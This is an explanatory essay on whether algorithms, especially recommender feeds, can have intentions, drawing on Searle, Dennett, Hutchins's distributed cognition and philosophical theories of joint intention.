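# Can algorithms have intentions? Collective intentionality and distributed cognition in algorithmic systems

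## What intention, goal and algorithm mean in this debate

An algorithm, in the textbook sense, is a procedure that a computer can carry out in a finite number of steps. An intention is a commitment to bring something about, and it guides action and further planning. Most philosophers who write about intentions have people in mind. Algorithms now order search results, match drivers to passengers and fill video feeds, and people talk about them much as they talk about each other, saying that a feed "wants my attention" or that an app "is trying to keep me here". Whether such talk can be literally true is a question partly about minds, partly about groups and organisations, and partly about how the software works.

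Ed Finn, a literary scholar who founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, raised the question in the title of his 2017 book *What Algorithms Want*. His answer in the book is that algorithms want, or that we design them to want, "to know us completely", a claim Toscano (2022) quotes in *But seriously* in order to dispute it. Finn was more guarded when the magazine New Humanist asked him whether algorithms have intention or agency. "For the most part, no," he replied, though he saw "a few glimpses of real intention" in the DeepMind program that taught itself to play Atari games. He suggested measuring intention by how often algorithms surprise us, but a story he tells in the same interview counts against that measure. In 1997 a very strange move by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is said to have convinced Garry Kasparov that he faced a profound intelligence.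 The move was the result of a bug, which IBM's engineers quietly corrected after the game. Surprise shows only that the observer failed to predict something, and a bug can cause that as easily as a plan can.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "intentionality", which in philosophy means the property of being about something or directed at it. Franz Brentano revived the medieval term in the nineteenth century as the mark of the mental. He held that every mental state has an object, the thing believed, loved or wanted, and that this object need not exist. Intentionality is much broader than intention. A belief that the shop is shut is about the shop, but someone can hold it without intending anything. Toscano also distinguishes an intentionality from a purpose, a design or an intention to do something.

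A person who says a feed has intentionality could be making any of three claims. The first is that the feed has states about something, such as a prediction about a viewer. The second is that it has a goal, meaning an outcome its behaviour serves to bring about, whether or not anything inside it represents that outcome. The third is that it has an intention.

In simple cases, one of these claims can be true without the others. A road map is about a territory, and can be wrong about it, but a map does nothing and so has no goal. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm, and if someone opens a window it makes up the loss. Its behaviour serves to reach one outcome, so it has a goal in the thin sense just given. Whether it has states about anything is disputed. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats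 can be said to have beliefs. The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), thought the remark absurd. He wrote that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and that "the thermostat is not a candidate". He admitted that he was asserting this without argument. Either way, a thermostat makes no plans and so has no intention.

A person who intends to cook dinner has all three. Her intention is about the dinner, and it leads her to go to the shop. It also constrains her other plans, so she turns down an invitation for seven o'clock and looks for another shop if the first is shut. A video feed falls somewhere between the thermostat and the cook. Its software stores numbers that engineers interpret as predictions about a viewer, and the order in which it shows videos tends to increase some measured quantity, such as time spent watching.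 It is much harder to tell whether anything in the feed amounts to a commitment.

### Original and derived intentionality

A map of France is about France only because people draw it and read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A thing has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right, as human thoughts are on the traditional view. The distinction matters for feeds because an intention has to be about the intended outcome. If the numbers inside a recommender are about a viewer only in the way that a map is about France, then any intention we read into them seems to be ours.

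Searle argued that computer programs can never have more than the derived kind. His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man ate a hamburger that arrived burned. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English for matching some Chinese symbols to others by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it. He follows the rules to pass symbols back, and in time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks in the room.

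SIUE's *Searle*, a set of teaching notes, sets out Searle's argument that no program is enough for a mind. Programs are formal, or syntactic, while minds have contents, or semantics. Syntax is not enough for semantics because the same formal system can be interpreted in endlessly many ways. Searle placed the aboutness that computers appear to have "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". He thought we find it natural to say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes. Finn comes close to this in an interview, ASU News' *What do algorithms really want?* (2017), where he describes algorithms as ways to extend and magnify our own thinking.

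The "systems reply" bears more directly on feeds than the other replies Searle collected. It holds that the man in the room is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. He added that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were sufficient for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since it also processes information at some level of description. Defenders of the reply can say that the man now houses two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle considered this version and objected that the second system knows only which squiggle follows which. But whether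 it knows more than that is the point in dispute, so his answer can be accused of begging the question, which was his own complaint about the systems reply.

Even if Searle's argument is sound, it does not rule out one of the three claims, that a feed has a goal in the thin sense, as a thermostat does. His conclusion concerns states that are about something, and an intention requires such a state while a goal in the thin sense does not.

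Daniel Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, denied that people have original intentionality, rather than claiming it for machines. He began with the coin-checker in an American soft-drink machine. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a certain state, and now and then it enters the same state for a worthless slug. We call the second case a mistake only because the designers, owners and users wanted a quarter-detector. In Panama, some quarter-balboa coins were struck from the same stock as American quarters, and standard machines accept them as quarters. If the machine is shipped there and the local drinks franchise picks it for its ability to accept these coins, the same physical state comes to mean "quarter-balboa" and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

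Few people would object to this in the case of a vending machine. Dennett then imagined someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect the sleeping capsule. For four centuries the robot must find energy, avoid danger and bargain with rival robots. It will form secondary goals, some of them bad for the sleeper. On the usual view, all of its intentionality is still derived, because it exists only to serve its owner. But Richard Dawkins had described human beings in the same terms, as survival machines that evolution built to serve genes. Anyone who holds that the robot's intentionality is derived should therefore accept that ours is too. In a passage that Nanay (2006) quotes, Dennett calls human intentionality "highly derived", in the same way as that of robots, maps and books.

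Dennett himself raised the obvious difficulty that evolution has no mind, so literal intentionality would have to derive from a metaphorical kind. He answered that natural selection can favour a design for one reason and not another without representing the reason. Hearts, for example, survived because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm. This kind of function determines what an inner state means as far as anything does. When two readings of the function are equally well supported, no further fact decides between them.

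Fred Dretske, one of the philosophers Dennett was answering, rejected this last step. He held that a history of learning can give a state a definite meaning of its own, so a machine might acquire original intentionality even though it could not have it when it was built. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when that meaning is fixed, and that any such line is arbitrary. Both points apply with some force to recommender systems. The model behind a feed learns its predictions from viewers' responses rather than having them written by engineers, which on Dretske's view makes it a better candidate than a coin-checker. But it keeps learning for as long as it is in service, so its learning period has no natural end.

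If Dennett is right, nobody can dismiss a feed's goals merely because they came from elsewhere, since human goals did too. This does not show that feeds have intentions, because a map's aboutness is derived in the same sense and a map intends nothing. The difference between a map, a feed and a person would then have to lie in what each can do with its states.

### The intentional stance

Dennett draws that difference with the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting what a system will do. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Most people play against a chess program this way because tracing its calculations is impractical. The design stance instead predicts what a thing will do from what it was made to do, as when we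 expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. Computer scientists have since built formal tests for goals on this idea.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* reports that critics have attacked, "often intemperately", the suggestion that intentionality is rooted in a stance we are free to adopt or not. Searle made the main complaint in 1980, against similar talk in artificial intelligence. He argued that if the line between the mental and the nonmental depends on the observer, anyone could treat hurricanes as mental. Ruth Millikan is closer to Dennett and, like him, grounds meaning in natural selection. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), she traces their disagreement to his view that the intentional stance is more basic than the design stance.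 On that view, reading the purposes of a designer, or of evolution, always leaves some freedom of interpretation.

The stance is useful for predicting what a feed will do. Someone who supposes that the feed "wants" longer sessions will correctly expect more cookery videos after lingering on one. But the correct prediction does not show whether the want is in the software or in the people who tuned it. Understanding why the two are so hard to separate requires a rough knowledge of how such a system runs.

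### What a recommender system does

A recommender system selects and orders items for each user. When someone opens a video app, the system first narrows a catalogue of perhaps millions of videos to a few hundred candidates that resemble what this user or similar users have watched. A trained model then predicts whether the user would click on each candidate, finish it, share it or scroll past. A formula chosen by the company combines these predictions into a score for each video, and the app shows the videos in order of score. The app logs what the user does next, including which videos she ignores. Engineers retrain the model on these logs, often on an automatic schedule, so users' behaviour affects later predictions.

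People take part in every stage. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *What Algorithms Want by Ed Finn* retells Finn's account of Netflix. When Netflix was a mail service, it asked customers to rate films with stars. Streaming gave it more detailed and reliable evidence about what time of day people watched, what they watched in one long sitting, and how soon they gave up on a programme. Human "taggers" worked on these data and on the films to produce Netflix's very narrow genres, such as suspenseful foreign films with strong female leads. The company also used the data to decide what to produce, so what viewers watched shaped the catalogue from which the software then made recommendations. Finn argues that nobody can fully understand the Netflix series *House of Cards* apart from this circuit of customers, software, taggers and marketing.

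### The narrow and the wide sense of "algorithm"

In the narrow sense, the algorithm is only one part of that circuit, the procedure. In *Algorithms and Automation*, the anthropologist Ian Lowrie reduces computer scientists' definitions to a set of formal procedures that operate on given data and produce a given range of outputs in finite time. He also reports the view of Grigori, a data scientist in Moscow, that such procedures do little by themselves: "A recipe—even a really good one—isn't a bakery." A bakery also needs ovens, flour and customers, and a working algorithm needs processors, storage, data and an organisation that finds problems for it to solve. Lowrie calls the whole an "algorithmic assemblage".

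This is the wide sense of "algorithm", which Finn also uses. In his interview with New Humanist, he described these systems as tangles of software, policies, people, assumptions and hardware. Toscano goes further and defines an algorithm as a cultural practice, a script that links a community's shared intentionalities with its tools and procedures. "Algorithmic system" is a clearer name for the wide sense, meaning an algorithm together with the data, people, organisation and users that make it work in practice.

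The answer to Finn's question can depend on which sense of "algorithm" is meant. A procedure on paper has no behaviour, and therefore no goal or intention. Once it runs on live data, it has behaviour and may have a goal in the thin sense. Many writers go no further than that. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) requires an agent to have an intention of its own, an internal representation of the situation, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He finds none of these in AI systems, whose "intentions" come from outside, and he warns that talk of agency draws attention away from the companies and authorities that deploy the systems for their own purposes. That warning is sound whether or not algorithms can have intentions. His argument from outside origin is weaker, because Dennett used the same argument against human beings.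 Rehak also asserts that AI systems lack internal representations without offering a test for them.

The wide sense of "algorithm" makes it too easy to answer yes, because the algorithmic system then includes engineers who intend to raise viewing time. An office block also contains people with intentions, but no one concludes that the building intends anything. It is harder to establish whether the whole system has an intention of its own. Searle's Chinese room doesn't settle this, because the only person in the room knows no Chinese and the people who wrote the rules are outside it, whereas an algorithmic system in the wide sense includes the people who write its rules.

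An intention behind a feed could therefore belong to the running code, the designers, the company, the users or the whole system. Searle's view points to the designers and users, Rehak's to the organisation, and the systems reply to the whole system, while Dennett's allows that it could belong to the code. These candidates may have different aims for the same feed. An engineer may intend to improve a forecast of viewing time, the company to sell advertising, and the user to relax for ten minutes. The code may then order the videos in a way that keeps her watching for two hours, which none of them intended.

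## How thinking can be spread over people, tools and procedures

The systems reply to Searle's imaginary room holds that a whole made of people, rules and paper can understand something that none of its parts understands. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) studied a real case, the navigation team of a US Navy ship, and concluded that the team and its instruments computed as a single system. His book is the best-known argument for distributed cognition, the view that a system of people, tools and procedures can remember, compute and decide. If he is right, a video feed together with its engineers and viewers may also compute as a whole, though whether it can intend anything as a whole is a separate question.

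In 1984 Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist and cognitive psychologist by training, was a civilian scientist at a Navy research laboratory in San Diego. He was free to choose his own subject, and he went to sea to study how individual navigators think at work. He only saw after that first period on board how much of the thinking the men did together.

### Fixing a ship's position

The ship, a helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the Palau, sailed before satellite positioning. Close to shore, the team had to find its position every few minutes, usually every three. In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, his critical 1998 review of the book, Shalizi points out that one person can do the whole job if he isn't too rushed. Three minutes is too little time for one person, so the Navy divides the work.

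Each round begins with a choice of three landmarks that appear on the chart, such as a lighthouse, a water tower and the end of a pier. On each side of the ship, a sailor stands at an alidade, a telescopic sight mounted over a compass scale. A motor-driven gyrocompass keeps the scale aligned with true north. At a signal over the telephone line, the sailors aim at the landmarks and read off their bearings in degrees clockwise from north. They report the bearings by telephone to a recorder at the chart table, who writes them in a log. The plotter sets each bearing on a one-armed protractor, lines the protractor up with the landmark on the chart and draws a pencil line on which the ship must lie. Two lines give a point, and the third is a check. The three lines rarely meet exactly, and the size of the small triangle they form shows how well the bearings agree. The plotter then uses the ship's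 heading and speed to estimate its position at the next fix, which helps in choosing the next landmarks.

Hutchins describes this as computation, which he defines as "the propagation of representational state across a variety of media". A representational state is an arrangement of some medium that stands for something. The direction of the lighthouse is represented first by the angle of a sight, then by a number that a sailor reads and speaks, then by digits in a log, then by the setting of a protractor and finally by a line on paper. The medium changes at each step so that the next person or tool can use the result, but the direction stays the same. The definition applies equally to processes inside and outside the head, and Hutchins makes no special commitment about what happens inside the navigators' heads.

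Some of the tools replace a hard task with an easy one. To find the ship's speed, the navigator opens a pair of dividers to the distance between two successive positions on the chart, moves them to a printed scale of yards, reads 1,500 and drops the last two zeros to get 15 knots. This works only because the positions are taken three minutes apart. A ship that covers 1,500 yards in three minutes would cover 30,000 in an hour, which is about 15 nautical miles of roughly 2,000 yards each. The navigator, the dividers, the scale and the three-minute routine together produce the speed without his doing any division, and the surveyors and printers who made the chart did part of the work years earlier.

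Hutchins argues that groups must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing their members individually. He explored one such property by simulating several small neural networks that each interpreted the same situation while exchanging signals with the others. Networks that influenced one another strongly from the start could settle on a shared interpretation before taking proper account of the evidence, and the same networks could do better when they were connected more loosely. A company's pattern of meetings might likewise affect what it learns about its feed, however able its engineers are.

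### When the gyrocompass failed

In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) describes watching the system on the Palau reorganise after an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass as the ship was entering harbour. The sailors at the sights could still measure angles, but only relative to the ship's bow. The plotter needed directions relative to true north, so the team had to convert every bearing by hand, starting from the magnetic compass.

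A magnetic compass needs two corrections. One is for variation, which a U.S. Navy manual defines as the error that arises because the magnetic and geographical poles do not coincide. It differs from place to place, and charts give its value. The other is for deviation, an error that comes from the magnetism of the vessel itself and changes with its heading. Suppose the compass reads 090, or due east, the deviation is +2 and the variation is +12. The ship's magnetic heading is then 092 and its true heading 104. If the lighthouse is 45 degrees to the right of the bow, its true bearing is

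090 + 2 + 12 + 045 = 149.

Such conversions are routine, and *Compass Conversions*, a chapter from a navigation manual, includes them as an exercise. They were difficult for the team because it had to do them for three landmarks every few minutes, in a harbour, with several people each holding some of the numbers.

Addition gives the same answer in any order, so the team could divide the work in many ways. Someone could add 90 and 45 first and then a combined correction of 14, for example. But some ways take less effort than others. As long as the ship keeps its heading, the first three numbers in the sum are the same for every landmark. Adding all four numbers again for each landmark takes three additions per landmark and nine per fix, while working out the true heading once, with two additions, and then adding each relative bearing takes only five per fix.

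The team arrived at a stable pattern of work without first comparing these methods. It came after what *Organizing Work by Adaptation* describes as a "rather chaotic search" through ways of ordering the sum and dividing it between people. Hutchins thinks conscious reflection produced some of their response, but he argues that the division of labour came about as each man adapted to what seemed to be the demands of his own task. For example, a man tired of waiting for a figure may start to work it out himself, which frees the colleague who used to supply it to do something else. The resulting arrangement was the kind one would hope to get from a good designer.

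On Hutchins's account, no one on the team had the new division of labour in mind before it existed, though the men may have noticed it later and kept to it on purpose. Each man intended to get the next bearing onto the chart, and perhaps to save himself some arithmetic. Hutchins concludes that the solution was "discovered by the organization itself before it was discovered by any of the participants".

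"Discovered" is a strong word for this because it suggests a searcher who would recognise the answer, whereas Hutchins's evidence is that many small adjustments added up to a good arrangement. Dennett describes natural selection as also reaching good designs without representing the reasons for them. An intention has to represent its outcome beforehand and guide the steps towards it. If Hutchins is right about the incident, nothing on the bridge represented the new division of labour until the men were already working that way. However, this is a single incident, and Hutchins relied on recordings of what the men said, so he could have missed a plan that one of them made silently.

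In the same year as the book, Hutchins published *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, a study of how airline crews prepare to land. The safe speed for each wing setting depends on the aircraft's weight. The crew look up the speeds for that weight on a card and set small movable markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of the airspeed dial. The pilots then do not have to recall the numbers, because they can compare the needle with the markers. A complete theory of each pilot's memory would therefore leave out much of how the cockpit keeps track of the speeds, although the crew still decide whether to land.

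### From one click to the next

We can trace a recommendation the same way as a bearing. Suppose a woman opens a video app and taps on a film about baking bread. Her phone sends a message to the company's servers, where software logs her account number, the video's number, the time and how many seconds she watched. The system may add the film to the list of recent views that the model takes as input, which changes the next predictions about her without changing the model. The log entry may also become one of millions of training examples when the company next retrains the model. The training program then adjusts the model's numerical weights so that its predictions fit the examples a little better.

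The next time she opens the app, the model predicts that she would watch four minutes of a video about sourdough and three minutes of one about kitchen knives. The sourdough video is ranked first and she taps it, which adds another row to the log. The whole loop computes by Hutchins's definition, and the woman is part of it whether or not she knows that her taps are used as data.

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson described such loops long before feeds existed. *Automating Creativity* (2019) quotes his remark that a computer "is only an arc of a larger circuit" that includes a person and an environment. He thought the whole circuit could rightly be said to show mental characteristics, because it works by trial and error. A feed also works by trial and error, which is a reason to think that the system has a goal in the thin sense, as a thermostat does. It is a weak reason to think that the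 system has an intention, because trial and error can improve a result that nobody planned, as it did for the navigation team.

Errors are harder to detect in the feed than on the ship. The lighthouse stays in place even if the plotter draws his lines badly, so a wrong bearing tends to produce a large triangle. A feed has no such fixed landmark. The log holds responses only to the videos that the app displayed, and placing a video at the top of the screen makes a tap more likely. Schinkel (2023), in *Steps to an Ecology of Algorithms*, observes that algorithms increasingly operate "on algorithmically sorted worlds". After a month of baking videos, the log contains plenty of evidence that the woman likes them and almost none about whether she would have preferred videos of whales. Her apparent taste is partly a product of earlier rankings, so it is a poor guide to what she wanted at the start.

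Neither trace shows whether the system intends anything. The fix cycle gives the ship's position whether the captain is heading for San Diego, leaving it or drifting with the engines off. The destination comes from his orders, and a complete account of how bearings get from the sights to the chart could omit it. Hutchins borrows a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves from the representations and steps it uses and from the physical parts that carry them out. In this scheme, Western and Micronesian navigators solve the same problem by very different methods. A description at all three levels can explain how a crew finds its position without showing who is committed to reaching port.

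Similarly, tracing a recommendation shows how a tap on a bread video puts sourdough at the top of the screen, but not whether anything in the system is committed to longer viewing in the way that someone who intends to cook dinner is committed to cooking it.

### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a bolder claim about tools in *The Extended Mind* (1998). If a process would count as part of someone's thinking when it happens in the head, they argued, it should also count when it happens outside. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga hears of the same exhibition, remembers the address and goes. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does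 for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They noted that he always has the notebook with him, consults it easily, trusts what it contains and wrote the information down because he had accepted it.

A viewer, by contrast, cannot easily consult a feed's log, never endorsed its contents, and may not know what is in it. The extended-mind thesis therefore gives little reason to treat the log as part of her mind, or the feed's behaviour as an extension of what she intends. The thesis also concerns minds that belong to one person, whereas the system Hutchins describes has no single owner.

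Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a tool can affect someone's thinking constantly and reliably without being part of it, and that Clark and Chalmers confuse the two. They joked that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also proposed that cognitive processes must involve content that does not depend on anyone's conventions, which is close to requiring original intentionality. Otto's notebook fails this test, as do maps and the numbers in a ship's log.

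Clark replied that nobody supposes the pencil thinks. A single neuron does not think either, but it can be part of a system that does. This answers the joke, and Hutchins can give the same answer, since he says that the team computes, not the dividers. But the reply shows only that the parts of a thinking system need not think. It gives no reason to believe that a particular combination, such as a viewer and a log, is a thinking system. Anyone who accepts Dennett's view that human content is also derived will think Adams and Aizawa's test too strict, because brains would fail it.

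Toscano, who builds his account of algorithms on distributed cognition, mentions these critics but declines to answer them because he thinks they rely on an essentialist idea of cognition. But someone can doubt that a viewer and a log form one mind without having any theory of what minds essentially are. The philosopher Robert Rupert is more cautious. He holds that all thinking may happen in the head, but that nobody can understand it without studying how people exploit their surroundings. On this view, anyone explaining why a woman watched for two hours would still have to study the whole loop.

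Shalizi applies the objection to Hutchins's ship. He doubts that anything Hutchins found conflicts with the ordinary view of individual problem-solvers working in an unusual environment. The chart, he writes, is an external representation for the quartermaster and not an internal one for the ship. Every representation on the bridge can be assigned to a particular person, whereas nobody can assign one of our ideas to a particular neuron. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins repeats the charge from the last chapter of his book that cognitive science made a category error when it mistook the abilities of people working with others and with tools for abilities inside the person. He can fairly say that a navigator without a chart could not do what the team does. This shows that the team has abilities its members lack, which Shalizi can accept, but not that the team has representations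 of its own.

No member of the team represented the new division of labour in advance, but that does not make it an exception, because it was a pattern in what the men did, and a pattern of activity need not represent anything. A recommender is a better case by Shalizi's standard. A viewer's taste for bread is usually spread over many numbers in a trained model, and perhaps no engineer knows about it. If those numbers do represent her taste, however, the representation is in the model, which would support a claim about the code rather than about a larger whole that includes the company and its users.

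### Whether people and things play the same part

Activity theorists object to describing people and tools in the same terms. Their approach began with the Soviet psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Aleksei Leontiev, and it explains what people do by their motives. Leontiev's example is a hunt in which one man, the beater, frightens the animals away from himself. Driving away food makes sense for a hungry man only because other hunters are waiting in ambush and he expects a share of the meat. In the 1990s the American anthropologist Bonnie Nardi used the theory to criticise distributed cognition for treating people and artefacts as equivalent. A tool such as the beater's stick has no motive. An alidade can break, but it can't be bored or ambitious or refuse to take a bearing, as a sailor on the bridge can.

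Hutchins could accept much of this. He writes that his system contains people "who cannot be described entirely in computational terms", and that rank and military identity affect how they talk to one another. He can describe a sailor and an alidade in the same terms when tracing a bearing without implying that they are alike in other ways. For a feed, the activity theorists' point suggests looking for intentions among the engineers, managers and viewers. The point is less decisive about the trained model, because Leontiev had ordinary tools in mind. His theory starts from the assumption that tools have no motives, so it does not test whether a machine that learns could acquire one.

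Bruno Latour, a French sociologist and a founder of actor-network theory, described people and things in the same terms, as actors that make a difference to what others do. A speed bump, for instance, slows drivers much as a police officer would. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he considered whether guns kill people or people do. He argued that a man with a gun is a different actor from the man or the gun alone, and may pursue a new goal, as when someone who meant only to injure now wants to kill. Latour concluded that purposeful action belongs to institutions and arrangements, not to objects or human beings by themselves.

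On Latour's view, a feed as a whole might well have purposes, and the two-hour session that neither the viewer nor the company intended could be one of them. But his example supports a weaker claim, since the gun changes what the man wants and the new intention is still the man's. A viewer may likewise come to want another video, or may keep watching without forming any intention. Explaining the two hours may require the whole arrangement, but explaining a traffic jam also requires many drivers and a road, and nobody intends the jam. Latour describes people and things in the same terms, but this is not evidence that both have intentions, because he adopted those terms as a method before looking at any case.

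Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, found evidence that working with a machine differs from working with another person. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) she filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had given the system a plan for each job, and it selected its next instruction by comparing the users' actions with the plan. But it could detect only a few actions, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. It registered nothing when the users talked, pointed or puzzled over the instructions. Sometimes they made a mistake that its sensors could not distinguish from a correct step. The next instruction then appeared, and they took it as a sign that they had done the right thing. Two people who misunderstand each other in this way can usually sort it out by asking what the other meant.

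In her later book *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), Suchman agreed with Latour that people and machines shape each other, but denied that their roles are symmetrical, because people put such arrangements together. The limits on what the copier could detect are a narrower problem that better sensors might reduce. A modern feed has far more data about its users, but much of it still concerns taps and minutes. If the woman falls asleep during the bread video, the log may show forty minutes of viewing. If she watches a cruel video to the end because it appals her, the record may look the same as if she had enjoyed it. Companies can add surveys and "not interested" buttons, and a conversational app can prompt her to say what she wants. Without such input, the system has only data about her behaviour, and very different intentions can produce the same behaviour.

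## How people form a joint intention, and whether an algorithm can share in it

Two crowds can also make the same movements with different intentions. In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), Searle imagined people sitting around a park who all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. He then imagined an outdoor ballet in which every dancer runs to one spot. The two groups could move in exactly the same way, but only the dancers are doing something together. Each person in the park runs to keep dry, whatever the others do, while each dancer runs as her part of the ballet.

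The dancers have a joint intention, which is the intention of two or more parties to do something together. If a viewer and a feed, or a user and a chatbot, could have one, an algorithm might share in an intention even if it could not form one alone. A joint intention takes more than similar plans and knowledge of each other's plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* points out that two tourists may each plan to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and know of the other's plan, but still have purely individual intentions.

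### What makes an intention joint

Searle placed the difference in each dancer's mind. She has a "we-intention", which she could express as "we are performing this part of the ballet", and her intention to run depends on it. Searle set two limits on any theory of joint intention, and Ludwig (2007) accepts both in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*. The first is that society consists only of individuals, so there is no group mind to have the intention. The second is that what a person intends cannot depend on whether he is right about the world around him.

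Oddly, the second limit implies that a person can have a we-intention without a partner, although a joint intention requires one. Suppose a man pushes a stalled car and thinks that someone beside him is pushing too, when the other man is only stretching his calves before a run. On Searle's view, the first man still has a we-intention, and he would have it even if he had hallucinated his helper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* observes that Searle says little about how different people's we-intentions have to fit together.

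Searle thought we-intentions could not be broken down into ordinary ones. The philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had proposed such a breakdown in 1988. On their definition, a member of a group must intend to do her part, believe that the conditions for success hold, and believe that the members mutually believe this. Searle replied with a class of business school graduates who have all read Adam Smith on the invisible hand. Each sets out to get rich, believing that this is his part in helping humanity and that the others are doing theirs. They fit the definition, but they act independently and so have no we-intention. Requiring each to intend to do his part in a *joint* activity would not help, because that is the notion the definition was meant to explain. Ludwig is more hopeful that we-intentions can be broken down. He thinks they differ from ordinary intentions in what each person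 intends, and he finds it unclear what "we intend" could mean as a description of one person's mind.

Tuomela later moved closer to Searle. He distinguished cooperation in the "I-mode", where people work together for private reasons, from the "we-mode", where they act as members of a group. In the we-mode, they share a group reason and a collective commitment to the aim, which none of them has achieved until all have. Two strangers can split a taxi fare in the I-mode, each to save money. But joint intention in general does not seem to require shared reasons, since politicians from rival parties pass laws together even when each finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

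Margaret Gilbert starts from what people owe one another. If Jack and Sue are out for a walk together and Jack goes too fast for Sue to keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him, as she would not be if he were a stranger who happened to be going the same way. Gilbert infers that a joint commitment binds them. It comes into force when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other, and neither can cancel it alone. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, discusses Gilbert's case of two people who each secretly lose the will to finish what they started. Gilbert holds that they still jointly intend to finish until one of them speaks up. Roelofs thinks that only the commitment remains, which seems the more natural description.

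Michael Bratman denies that joint intention requires any such obligation. In one of his examples, two admirers of Ayn Rand, a novelist who championed self-interest, sing a duet after each has told the other "no obligations". He also gives immoral cases, such as two men who pillage a village together. Gilbert replies that the pillagers do have obligations to each other, but not moral ones. It is harder to see what the singers owe each other once both have disclaimed any obligation.

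For Bratman, an intention is part of a plan, as it was for the woman who turned down an invitation because she meant to cook dinner. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) builds joint intention out of such plans. Suppose that you and I intend to travel to Boston together. Each of us intends that we both go, and that we go partly because the other intends it, which rules out my forcing you into the boot of my car. We intend to go by detailed plans that are compatible, or "mesh", and to respond to each other along the way. Each of our intentions will last only if the other's does. All this is out in the open between us.

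Bratman also uses this mutual dependence to answer a puzzle raised by the philosopher David Velleman. If I can intend only what I take to be up to me, how can I intend that we go to Boston when whether you go is up to you? Bratman replies that if I can count on you to keep your intention as long as I keep mine, I can be confident that we will go if I stick to my plan, and you can be equally confident.

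In an earlier draft of *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) contrasted two friends walking down Fifth Avenue with a stranger who walks beside them, matching their pace without bumping into anyone. All three know what the others are doing, and each does what suits him best given what the others do. But the stranger does not intend that the three of them walk together. He might be glad to delay the friends, and he may not be inclined to help if one of them stumbles.

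Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for joint intention, not as necessary, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms could play the same role. An algorithm that fails one of his conditions may therefore still be capable of joint intention, although his account cannot be used to show that it is.

### What happens when a partner stops

The psychologist Michael Tomasello bases his theory of how human thinking evolved on joint goals. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he holds that our ancestors came to depend on one another for survival, and many of our most powerful ways of thinking arose to cope with this. A hunter with a partner has to consider what the partner can see and what the partner expects of him. On this account, thinking about other people's thoughts developed to coordinate joint work, and the idea of an objective fact developed to settle differences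 between points of view.

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, retells the theory in two steps. About two million years ago, a change in ecology forced early humans to hunt together or starve. Then, about 150,000 years ago, groups grew too large for everyone to know everyone, and conventions allowed strangers to coordinate. Chimpanzees also hunt monkeys in groups, but Tomasello thinks each acts for himself, like picnickers who all run from the rain. Each wants the monkey for himself and tries to grab all of it after the kill.

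An experiment from his institute in Leipzig is the best-known evidence for the contrast. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, tested 32 children, half 18 months old and half 24 months. Each child worked with a man on four tasks that needed two people. In one, one partner had to push a cylinder up from below and hold it there while the other took out a toy. In another, they had to pull opposite ends of a tube too long for a child to open alone. The other two were games with no prize. In one of these, the players bounced a wooden block on a small trampoline that collapsed unless someone held each side.

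The man played his part in the first two rounds of each task. In the third and fourth, he stopped for 15 seconds, looked at the child and did not respond. Every child tried at least once to communicate with him to bring him back. Three young chimpanzees, raised by humans, did the same four tasks with a person they knew well. They took no interest in the games, and none tried to communicate with the partner to bring them back.

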